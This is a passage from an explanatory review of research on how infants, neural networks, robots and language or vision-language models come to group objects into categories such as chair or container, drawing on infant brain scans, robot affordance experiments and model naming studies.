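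Stoinski and colleagues also found that large and small animals produced different responses. The difference remained when they used only the kinds of animal from the 2013 experiment, and they could not explain why their results differed from the earlier ones. They studied only three people, but collected an unusually large amount of data from each. If the finding holds, responses to large and small animals are less similar than they seemed, and both the action and shape explanations were meant to account for that similarity.

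### Before babies can grasp

Two-month-old babies look at things but cannot yet deliberately pick them up. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) obtained usable brain scans from 101 awake two-month-olds, 44 nine-month-olds and 17 adults for *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*. Everyone saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, and each category contained either animate things, large inanimate objects or small inanimate objects.

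If the brain separates two groups of things, pictures from the same group should produce more similar activity than pictures from different groups. The table shows the correlation between the activity and this expected pattern, after the researchers allowed for the size, elongation, colour and compactness of the things in the pictures.

| Division | Two months | Nine months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
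| Animate and inanimate | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Large and small inanimate | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

The division by size was weak but statistically clear at two months, so it can begin before a child has grasped any objects. It was much stronger by nine months. Handling objects could have contributed to the increase, and so could seven more months of looking at them.

These divisions might also appear early because evolution prepared the brain for them. But the babies' responses resembled those of a neural network, and O'Doherty and colleagues conclude that the features involved can be learned from visual input. The division by animacy also appears in people blind from birth, so sight cannot be its only source.

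Pictures from the same basic-level category also produced similar activity in babies' brains at two months. But the activity differed about as strongly between animate and inanimate things, so the basic level did not clearly stand out.

### Networks that only see

Huang and colleagues looked for information about objects' real-world size in AlexNet, one of the networks in the original cue-conflict test. They recorded one layer's responses to 50,000 photographs and used principal component analysis to find the axes along which these responses varied most. Only the axis with the second most variation carried information about size. When the researchers removed it, the network's accuracy at naming objects fell from 52.6% to 48.5%.

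Position on this axis roughly followed the logarithm of an object's size, so the step from 10 centimetres to 1 metre was about as large as the step from 1 metre to 10 metres. By contrast, people's judgements of what they can do with an object change sharply near the size of the human body. Huang and colleagues describe fitting only smooth curves, so their analysis does not establish whether the network shows a similar sharp change.

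An untrained version of AlexNet had no size axis, so the axis came from learning. Networks trained only to separate living things from artefacts, or to sort things into 19 superordinate categories, also developed it, so it did not depend on how specific the labels were. A network trained on single objects without backgrounds developed it too, though it could not have learned the size of a cup from seeing cups on tables. The original trained AlexNet could separate large objects from small ones using silhouettes alone and, somewhat less well, using texture alone, whereas the human cortex did not respond to size in the textures.

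These axes have no position in physical space, so they cannot explain why similar preferences lie together in the brain. Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, added a simple model of layout called a self-organising map, a grid of 400 units that each have a preferred pattern of activity in AlexNet. For each photograph, the unit whose preferred pattern is closest to AlexNet's response changes that pattern slightly to match the response better, and its neighbours' patterns shift in the same direction. After many photographs, neighbouring units have similar preferences.

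The finished map had large zones that responded more strongly to animals or to objects, and to large or to small things. It also had smaller clusters for faces and for scenes. Texforms produced nearly the same large zones as recognisable pictures, with correlations of 0.93 for animacy and 0.85 for size. The large zones did not appear when Doshi and Konkle built the map from raw pixels or from an untrained network. Networks trained without labels gave similar but less clear maps. Neither the networks nor the map had any information about action, so training on photographs is enough to produce both divisions.

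The map separated large animals from small ones, giving four kinds of zone instead of three. Doshi and Konkle counted this as a difference from the brain, but Stoinski and colleagues' results suggest that the brain may also separate animals by size. The map's two divisions ran at right angles to each other, whereas in the brain both run outwards from the midline. The map also had a distinct cluster for cars, which the brain lacks.

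### Photographs taken by people

A network can find the same broad divisions as people and still use them differently. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compared the dimensions behind people's judgements of similarity with those in networks, and found that people relied mainly on what things are and networks mainly on how they look. Many of the networks' dimensions seemed to match human ones, but closer tests showed the match was only approximate.

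In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that the pictures and task a network was trained on had much larger effects on how well it matched people's judgements of similarity than its size and design, which had almost none. In Doshi and Konkle's work, a network trained on a collection of pictures with fewer kinds of animal produced a map slightly closer to the three-zone pattern.

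People usually photograph things that interest them, often from about their own eye level. A network that learns from such pictures will see many tables from above and few from below, where a mouse would see them. Viewpoint also matters in the brain. According to *Object Vision in a Structured World*, the parts of the view that an area of high-level visual cortex responds to are closely linked to where objects usually appear.

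Huang and colleagues' experiments rule out some ways photographers could have created the size axis. The axis remained when the backgrounds were removed, and changing how large the objects appeared in the test pictures did not affect the network's sensitivity to their real size. But the photographers' choices of objects and angles could still have created the axis.

People also design many objects to fit their own bodies, so some of the link between size and shape may come from human design rather than gravity. To find out how much, researchers could train a network on video from a camera carried by a small animal in a place with pebbles, shells, boulders and fallen trees but nothing made by people. If size were still one of the network's main axes, neither human viewpoint nor human design could explain this.

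## Robots that learn what objects afford

Unlike the networks that learned to separate large objects from small ones, robots can move objects. Engineers can also change a robot's limbs, size and senses, which nobody can do to a person. In principle, they could run the same learning program on two different bodies and check whether the robots group things differently. But most research on what robots learn by acting has used one body at a time.

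### Actions, objects and effects

*Goal emulation and planning in perceptual space using learned affordances* (2011) describes the usual method. The robot first tries its actions on many objects, records what changes and sorts the changes into types, such as rolling away or staying put. It then learns which visible features of an object predict each type of change for each action. After that, it can look at a new object and predict what a push will do.

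In an early example, *Learning About Objects Through Action*, Fitzpatrick, Metta and colleagues had a robot called Cog poke a bottle, a toy car, a cube and a ball about 100 times each with a flipper. Cog learned that the bottle tends to roll at right angles to its long axis and the car along its own. When it had to choose the poke most likely to make an object roll, it made 15 mistakes in 100 attempts, 12 of them because of imprecise arm movements. Cog kept a separate record for each object and did not form any groups, although sorting the objects by whether they roll would put the bottle, the car and the ball together.

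Montesano, Lopes and colleagues (2007), in *Modeling Affordances using Bayesian networks*, developed a more general method with Baltazar, a robot with a head, a torso and one arm. In each of 250 trials, someone placed a ball or a box in front of Baltazar, which randomly selected whether to grasp, tap or touch it. The robot recorded the object's colour, shape and size, how fast the object and the hand moved, and how far apart they were. Nobody told it whether an action had succeeded.

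The researchers represented these quantities with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. The program had to learn where the arrows go. For a possible diagram *G* and the data *D* from the trials,

P(*G*|*D*) ∝ P(*D*|*G*) × P(*G*)

so a diagram scores well if it makes the recorded effects likely. There were too many diagrams to check them all, so the program sampled them, favouring the more probable ones. With a good diagram, the robot can calculate P(effect | action, object features) to predict what an action will do. It can also work backwards from an effect to the action that probably caused it.

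The most probable diagram had arrows to the effects from shape and size, but none from colour. The effects the robot could distinguish also depended on its sensors. Without a contact sensor, Baltazar could not tell tapping a box from touching it, because the box did not roll and the hand ended up in about the same place. With the sensor it could, since a tap makes only brief contact.

These results partly fit the way people name things. People call a ball a ball whatever its colour, and the results of Baltazar's actions on balls also gave grounds for ignoring colour. But size mattered in those results as well as shape, and people call both large and small balls "balls". Baltazar also didn't discover the two shapes by acting, because its program had already sorted the objects into balls and boxes by how they looked.

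### Solid, rollable and hollow

In *Bottom-Up Learning of Object Categories, Action Effects and Logical Rules*, Ugur and Piater (2015) grouped objects by the effects of a robot's actions on them. In a simulation, an arm with a gripper picked up, released and poked boxes, cylinders, spheres and hollow shapes. The program sorted the results of each action into types and put objects with the same set of results in the same category. The researchers then named the categories.

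| Action | "Solid" | "Rollable" | "Hollow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | Grasped | Grasped | Grasped |
| Release | Stays put | Stays put | Stays put |
| Poke from the front | Slides | Rolls off the table | Slides |
| Poke from the side | Slides | Rolls off the table | Slides |
| Poke from above | Blocks the finger | Blocks the finger | Finger goes in |

A fourth category, "unstable", contained thin objects that tumbled when released and that the robot could not safely poke. Four of the five actions had two possible results, so 2⁴ = 16 combinations were possible, but only three complete ones appeared. The effects of actions therefore tend to occur together, much as feathers and wings do. Part of this pattern was inevitable, because poking an object from the front and poking it from the side are nearly the same test.

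When a real robot arm used these categories to build towers, it classed two cups and a coffee mug as hollow, a ball as rollable and a cylindrical salt container as solid. This sorted the cups and the ball much as people would. But by the same tests a bucket or an open box would presumably also be hollow, so the category matches neither *cup* nor *tableware*. A category based on effects can also include an object in one position and exclude it in another. In an earlier simulation, a mobile robot learned that it could push aside spheres and cylinders lying on their sides, but not cubes or upright cylinders.

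The categories may be this coarse because the robot could perform so few actions, rather than because it had the wrong kind of body. It had only five actions for exploring single objects, far fewer than the movements Rosch's students listed for basic kinds of tool. Ugur and Piater mention that a mug becomes lighter when someone pours from it. A robot that could pour, drink and carry water might well separate mugs from buckets.

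The researchers' choices also affected how fine the categories were. When the arm stacked pairs of objects, the program found many types of result, and Ugur and Piater kept the five most common. They noted that merging these into three would be more intuitive, but that a person would have to choose that number.

### A bucket upside down

Griffith, Sinapov and colleagues (2011), in *A Behavior-Grounded Approach to Forming Object Categories*, used sound as well as movement. Their robot dropped a small block above an object such as a bucket, a basket or a flower pot, then grasped, moved, shook, flipped and dropped the object. It did this 100 times with each of ten objects upright and 100 times with each upside down.

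Six actions and two senses gave 12 ways of grouping the objects. Seven of these matched the human division into containers and non-containers better than chance. Grouping by the sound of flipping matched it perfectly, because the block fell out only if it had been inside. Grouping by the sound of the falling block put the soft containers in a third group, because wicker and foam muffled the sound. A program then looked for the single grouping that shared the most information with all 12. It found two groups that matched the human labels with one error in 20. The robot learned from these groups what containers look like and correctly classified 29 of 30 new objects by sight.

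These categories match a human word, *container*, but that is not a basic-level category. The robot grouped buckets with baskets, and put a bucket in a different category when it was upside down. A person would call it a bucket either way. The match is also less surprising because the researchers chose the objects and the block to study containers.

In *The Learning of Adjectives and Nouns from Affordance and Appearance Features*, Yürüten, Şahin and Kalkan (2013) more directly compared the appearance of objects with the effects of actions on them. Their robot, iCub, is about as big as a child of three and a half. It pushed, pulled and grasped 35 balls, boxes, cups and cylinders in 413 trials. The researchers described each object both by 88 numbers for its appearance and by how likely each of eight effects was after each of six actions. The robot learned nouns such as "cup" best from appearance,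 and adjectives such as "round" and "tall" best from the effects of actions.

This counts against the idea that action alone picks out the basic level, at least for a robot with six actions. But iCub never drank from a cup, and people supplied both the nouns and the names of the effects. The program also predicted the effects from the objects' appearance, so the two descriptions were not independent. Griffith and colleagues describe other research in which a robot looked at, squeezed and shook 40 objects, including eight categories of toys. When the robot combined sight, touch and sound, its groups closely resembled human ones.

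### Six bodies described in words

Some robots that explore objects learn people's categories from the start. In *Learning Relational Object Categories Using Behavioral Exploration and Multimodal Perception*, Sinapov, Schenck and Stoytchev (2014) had a robot handle 36 objects to learn the labels people had given them. Many robots of 2025 and 2026 get their categories even more directly, from vision-language models that learned them from people's images and text.

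Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026), in *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, tested whether vision-language models can work out what a robot with a body quite unlike a human's can do with objects. They described six robots in words, each with one special ability: scooping, pushing, lifting, cutting, picking or collecting. The lifting robot, for example, was a cylinder 30 centimetres wide and 50 high that could lift things it could get underneath. The researchers based the descriptions on a real robot but had not built the special tools.

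They showed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all since superseded, images of 100 kinds of object, including books, pebbles and metal rods. Real robots had filmed 14 of these, and a video generator made the images of the other 86. The models listed the objects they saw and what the robot could do with each, and the researchers compared the lists with human labels using the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

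TP is the number of correct answers, FP the number of wrong answers and FN the number of affordances the model missed. A model that found 35 of 100 affordances and gave five wrong answers would score 70 ÷ (70 + 5 + 65), or 0.5.

That was also the average score of the best model, Gemini, for the six robots. The models generally made few false claims but missed many real affordances. They did better when the action followed directly from the description, as with pushing and scooping. They also did better with food, litter and sports equipment than with construction items, perhaps because their training data show people using food and sports equipment more often.

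The models' answers were generally cautious, except about lifting and cutting. GPT and Claude often answered that the lifting robot could lift things on the ground, although it could lift only objects above it. The cutting robot could cut only paper, plastic or wood, but the models' answers also included a golf ball, a screwdriver and a paint pot. The last two may be partly right, since many screwdriver handles and paint pots are plastic.

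For comparison, the researchers also described a humanoid robot with "the same capabilities as a human". Claude scored 0.53, GPT 0.51 and Gemini 0.36. The models often suggested throwing a ball or squeezing a stuffed toy when the human labels covered only pushing, picking and lifting. Jones and colleagues see this as a bias towards common human actions, but a robot with human abilities can throw a ball, so these answers were correct for the body described and lost points only because the labels left them out. The models made far fewer such suggestions for the other six robots, so they adjusted to the bodies described.

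The experiment does not show whether a different body changes what a model calls an object. The researchers accepted any name close enough in meaning to the human label, so a shift from "mug" to "cup" could easily have gone unnoticed. Comparing answers for different bodies can also mislead if some answers are empty. Farzulla (2026), in *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models*, rechecked a study that gave a model seven different prompts. The model listed no objects in 363 of 3,213 responses, and the scoring counted each of these as completely different from whatever it was compared with. Leaving out the empty responses raised the average overlap in wording from 0.095 to 0.121.

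### One program for many bodies

A robot's policy is the program that turns what it senses into movements. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) explains that data from one robot arm is hard to use for training another because each arm has its own joints, gripper and cameras. Researchers now try to train a single policy for many bodies. *OmniAct* (2026) describes one trained on hundreds of thousands of computer-generated bodies. Training on only an eighth of them lowered its success by 26.8%. The policy adapted its movements to the body, gripping from above with one arm and from the side with another in the same task.

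If bodies shape categories, the internal groupings of such policies might differ from one body to another. *UniLatent* (2026) gives some evidence that they do early in training. Images of three kinds of robot arm produced separate clusters of internal features, which overlapped more as training went on. But the clusters may have been separate because the arms look different in the images, and the training was designed to make them overlap. The bodies were also quite similar, since the method covers only arms with seven joints and a two-jaw gripper. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) builds in similarity from the start by using only representations that should be alike across bodies for the same task.

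Human language can affect the groupings too. In *SALA* (2026), researchers sorted video clips of one robot performing pairs of actions in two types of scene. The system's features grouped the clips by scene without language, but by action after the researchers had aligned the features with language.

Some evidence suggests that the body still matters. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) measured how closely a model's representations of images and text matched a robot's movements. A closer match went with greater success at tasks, and this link weakened when the movements came from a mismatched body. However, *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026) reports that one model worked well on three very different robots. Its developers suggest that the robots share many object affordances, but did not measure this. None of these studies tested whether policies for different bodies group objects at the level of *chair*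 or of *furniture*.

### Changing only the body

Although engineers could build almost any body, the robots in these experiments mostly have arms and grippers that do roughly what a human hand does. Researchers also tend to choose objects that suit these robots. Griffith and colleagues left out objects too big for their robot to grasp, and Ugur and Piater's arm could grasp every object it encountered. This makes the experiments practical but excludes the objects for which a different body would matter most. In *Intelligence Across Embodiments*, Ai, Christensen and Su (2026) call for tests that better measure the differences between bodies, and argue that engineering correspondences between bodies limits what robots can learn in the long run.

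A better test would use simulated robots with very different bodies, such as an arm with a gripper, a snake, a machine the size of a mouse and another the size of an elephant. All would start with the same untrained learning program and the same needs, such as finding shelter and energy, and none would have access to human words or photographs. Some would live among stones, shells, plants and branches, and others among furniture and tools.

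Researchers could find out which level each kind of robot favours by having pairs with the same body ask each other for objects, using signals they invent themselves. The robots would be penalised for each new signal, to discourage them from inventing one for every object. If a signal first used for one kitchen chair came to cover armchairs but not tables, the robots would be naming things at the level of *chair*. The embodiment account predicts that the snake robots and the arm robots will often settle on different levels, especially for tools. If regularities in the world set the level, both kinds of robot should mostly settle on the same one, even if they use chairs for different things.

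Another program could learn from each robot's video without controlling a body or receiving records of the robot's actions. If it formed the same groups as the robot, acting would have added little to what the robot could learn by looking. The researchers would also have to choose the robots' needs and the penalty for sending a signal. Because either choice could favour broader or narrower categories, they would have to repeat the experiment with different needs and penalties to check that any difference between the robots came from their bodies.

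## Language models and vision-language models

Language models and vision-language models don't need bodies, but they learn from what people have written and photographed, whereas a robot could in principle learn about objects without any human language. If these models favour the basic level, then a mind can do so without a body of its own, though it may have to learn from people who have one.

### The names the models choose

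In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested two small open models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo. They showed each model 50 photographs from each of 565 basic-level categories and asked it to describe the main subject "in minimal words". Longer answers often contained names at several levels. They counted an answer as basic if it included the category's name.

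| Answers with the basic name | Llama 3.2 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 60% | 52% |
| Living things | 64% | 55% |
| Non-living things | 58% | 51% |
| All photographs, answering as an expert | 54% | 49% |

Sawyer and colleagues conclude that both models prefer basic names, and that the preference is somewhat weaker for artefacts than for living things, as they think it is in people. The models' preference is much weaker than that of Rosch's students, who nearly always gave the basic name. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, since "plane" would presumably not count as "airplane", although "golden retriever dog" would count as "dog". The researchers didn't separate the remaining answers into broader names, narrower names and mistakes, so the figures don't show how often the answer was "animal" or "Labrador" instead.

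In the expert condition, the model had to name the relevant kind of expert, claim to be one and then describe the object. It used basic-level names less often, as human experts do. But the first two steps used up part of a strict length limit, so some answers may have ended before the model described the object.

In *Prompting invokes expert-like downward shifts in multimodal models' conceptual hierarchies*, Leong and Lake had earlier found a clearer shift in GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could process images. When told to answer as an expert, GPT-4V used more specific names in the expert's field, but another model, LLaVA, did not. Outside that field, GPT-4V sometimes used more basic names than it did with no instructions, as it did for dogs when answering as a bird expert. A birdwatcher needs years before "robin" comes as easily as "bird", whereas GPT-4V changed level after a short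 instruction that presumably taught it nothing about birds or dogs. The level of its names therefore depends partly on whom it is imitating.

Models that learned only from text also handle the basic level better than the one above it. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 basic-level things, such as dogs and fir trees. They then gave eight models up to ten of the most readily produced kinds for each thing and tested which category name the models gave the highest probability. The models picked the right basic name out of 187 between 84% and 98% of the time, but the right superordinate out of only 12 between 38% and 64% of the time. However, many of the kinds contain the basic name. The Italian for "Christmas tree", for example, is *abete di Natale*, literally "Christmas fir", so a model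 could often find the right basic name by matching words alone.

The models did worse when they had to produce the kinds themselves. At best, about a quarter of their five most available examples matched people's. They also invented kinds, such as a "red California fir", by extending familiar phrases. But one model listed 26 real kinds of orchid where people had produced five, so a model can evidently know many subordinate names and still favour basic ones.

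### What text leaves out

A model can use the same names as people and still associate different attributes with them. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales covered attributes such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is. The other 11 covered the senses (six scales) and actions (five). Van Hoef and colleagues used these same 11 scales to study the basic-level advantage.

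The table gives the number of scales on which a model agreed with individual people at least about as well as people agreed with one another.

| Model | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, text only | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM, text only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini, text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

To find out what images added, Xu and colleagues measured how closely each scale was related to vision in the human ratings. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision, including touch and ease of imagining. The strength of a scale's relation to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, so images may not explain all of the improvement, but a general improvement would not obviously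 favour the visual scales. Images helped little with actions of the torso, for instance, which are only weakly related to vision in the human ratings.

All four models are now old, and further training can narrow the gap. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings. They measured how closely the distances between words in the model's ratings matched those in people's, and the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training only on Dutch ratings of the senses also raised the correlation for English ratings of movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. The model improved without having a body, though it learned from the judgements of people who have one.

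Newer models still differ from people in the attributes they list freely. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list properties of abstract concepts. They sorted the properties into types, such as sensorimotor and social, and compared how often each type came up for each word. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate at above 0.9. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. They came much closer to people when they only rated words on given scales. Rosch's first measure of the basic level relied on free lists, so a model's ratings could make its concepts look more human than its lists would. These words were abstract, though, and lists for concrete things such as chairs and dogs might match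 better.

### The odd one out

Another way to compare concepts is to present three objects and ask which is least like the other two. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares about 4.7 million such choices from each of GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision with a similar number made by humans. The choices covered 1,854 objects. GPT-3.5 received names and descriptions of the objects, and Gemini received photographs.

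From the choices, a program gave each object a score on each of 66 dimensions, such as being related to food or to animals. If *x*ᵢ is the list of scores for object *i*, the probability of pairing *i* with *j* and rejecting *k* is

P(*i*, *j*) = exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) ÷ [exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) + exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ₖ) + exp(*x*ⱼ·*x*ₖ)]

The product *x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ is large when both objects score highly on the same dimensions. If the product were 2 for a dog and a cat, and 0 for either animal paired with a hammer, the hammer would be the odd one out about 79% of the time.

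People and both models shared 38 of the 66 dimensions, though a correlation of only 0.2 was enough to count as shared. People also had dimensions for red, white and black that the models lacked. The models had separate dimensions for things like vegetables and headwear, where people relied on broader ones such as food. *Vegetable* and *headwear* are still more general than *carrot* and *hat*, so this difference doesn't necessarily show that the models prefer a more specific level. The test mostly shows how a mind groups things above the basic level, and GPT-3.5 received the objects' names at the start.

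Some of the shared dimensions probably concern how objects are used. *Mental representations of objects reflect the ways in which we interact* (2020) found that information about which actions apply to an object can predict most of the dimensions behind people's choices. Models can get much of that information from text.

More recent models still make different choices from people. E, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*. The models agreed with people on 37% to 41% of choices when they answered at once and on 52% to 55% when they reasoned first. Guessing would give 33%. Because people disagree with one another, even a perfect model of them could reach only about 69%.

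### Recalling uses or working them out

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) attributes language models' knowledge of affordances mostly to text, such as the many sentences in which people sit on chairs. A model's correct answer about what chairs are for may simply repeat such text. For *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025), Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado therefore wrote 20 new problems in which the usual tool was missing and the objects most associated with it were wrong answers. In one problem, a hot cake has to be taken out of the oven without oven gloves, and the options are a balloon, a saucepan lid, a chef's hat and a beach towel. The towel is the right answer, although the lid and the hat are more closely associated with kitchens.

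The 100 human participants answered correctly about 86% of the time. GPT-4o scored about 12 points lower when it gave only its answer, but reached 85% when it first evaluated each object. GPT-3.5 was much less accurate. In a second experiment, five extra options made the problems harder for both people and models. Replacing the words with pictures made little difference to people or GPT-4o, but reduced the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

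These results are hard to explain by simple association, which would have favoured the lid or the hat. They don't rule out memory, since people write about using towels to hold hot things. But text and images seem to be enough for a model to connect an object's properties with an unfamiliar use. People may solve the problems differently, as 65% said they had pictured the objects.

### Why "dog" is the likely answer

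Agreement between these models and people is weak evidence that the basic level comes from the world, because the models learned from people who already name things at that level. The way they learn makes this almost inevitable. Suppose that 90% of captions for photographs of Labradors say "dog", 8% say "Labrador" and 2% say "animal". If *p* is the share of captions that use a word and *q* is the probability the model gives it, training reduces the average penalty

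*L* = −Σ *p* ln *q*

The penalty is lowest when *q* equals *p* for every word. It would be 1.10 for a model that gave all three words the same probability, and 0.38 for one that had learned the captions' proportions. The second model would produce "dog". If dog breeders had written the captions and used "Labrador" in 90% of them, the same training on the same photographs would lead the model to produce "Labrador". In either case, the model would need to recognise what Labradors have in common, but the captions would determine which name it used.

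*Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* (2019) used the frequency of words in text to help predict which concepts in a hierarchy are basic. What a vision-language model calls something can depend on its language component as well as on the image, as *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found for colours. Names can also change how a model represents shapes internally, so looking inside a model doesn't remove the influence of human names. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), researchers taught models arbitrary names for unfamiliar shapes, and the shapes then became easier to identify from the internal activity of one model.

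Disagreement between a model and people can be more informative than agreement. If a model trained on vast amounts of human writing still rates movements differently from people, that suggests human ratings of movement are not easy to learn from writing.

### A shared world and people to talk to

A system that did not learn from people could still favour the basic level, for example because it encounters the same clusters of attributes as people do. This might be true of an animal, a robot or a network trained on unlabelled images, provided it can detect enough of the differences between chairs and tables.

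This reason no longer applies when a system works at a different scale. In a satellite image where each pixel covers a square ten metres across, a car takes up less than a tenth of a pixel. The system could not tell cars from vans, and would do better with categories such as *car park*, *road* and *field*. If each pixel covered a square 30 centimetres across, a car would be about 15 pixels long and *car* might become useful again. A system that analyses molecules would have even less use for *chair*. A wooden chair has much the same chemistry as a wooden table and very different chemistry from a plastic chair, so *wood* and *plastic* would predict more. Each of these categories includes only some chairs, along with other things, so neither is above or below *chair* in a hierarchy. The system might still have a middle level, perhaps *alcohol*, between *organic compound* and *ethanol*.

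Basic-level categories can also lose their advantage at the ordinary scale if a system sees too little variety. If a factory inspection camera sees only chairs, the word *chair* gives no information and its category utility is zero. *Armchair* or *chair with a cracked leg* would be more useful.

A system that has to talk to people, or predict what they will say, has a reason to use the same level of category they do, regardless of what it perceives. This applies to language models and to a satellite system that reports its findings in English. The satellite system could sort images one way and describe them another, so its words might not reveal its own categories.

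The best level for a name depends on the audience and the task. *When redundancy is useful* (2019) confirmed that people prefer basic names for objects, but found that they also consider whether the name identifies the right object, how much effort the alternatives take and how typical the object is. A system that talks to birdwatchers should say "robin", and one that orders stock from another computer may need a product code for one model of chair.

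Wildlife researchers often need to know an animal's species, and some vision-language models choose only among species names, so they can't answer "deer" when they are unsure. *Beyond Naming Accuracy* (2026) found that switching between common and scientific names changed the predicted species for about 53% of images from wildlife cameras. In most of those cases, both answers were wrong. A more specific level can therefore suit the users' purpose even when the system is unreliable at that level.

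### Human objects and human-like bodies

A machine that works in homes has another reason to share people's categories, even if it never speaks and has wheels instead of legs. People have divided their furniture and tools into kinds, and made the members of each kind similar. To fetch a hammer or put chairs around a table, the machine has to follow those divisions. It also has to use handles, switches and shelves placed for human hands.

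The reason applies only to jobs that depend on these differences. A robot vacuum cleaner, like the mouse-sized animal that shelters under furniture, may need no category narrower than *furniture* or even *obstacle*. A removal robot might group a piano with a wardrobe because both are heavy and hard to turn on stairs. In a warehouse where everything is moved in identical crates, *crate* could be the most useful category, whatever is inside. In a forest or on the seabed, there may be no human artefacts to shape a robot's categories.

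Having a similar body is a separate reason, and it would apply to a humanoid robot even in that forest. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes how an agent's estimate of what it can do becomes more precise as it moves and gets feedback. A robot with human proportions could learn that knee-high stumps and flat boulders will support it by trying to sit on them. But it would then have the category *thing to sit on*, which includes stumps, boulders and chairs. For it to form the category *chair*, the differences between them would also have to matter to it.

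A robot would also have to resemble people in its needs. A humanoid robot has hips and knees, but if its legs never tire, it may have no reason to sit down. Even if it learned the same movements as a person, the difference between a chair and a small table might not matter for what it does, since it could stand on either to reach a shelf. But a machine with a quite different shape would need to recognize which objects people can sit on if it had to help tired people.
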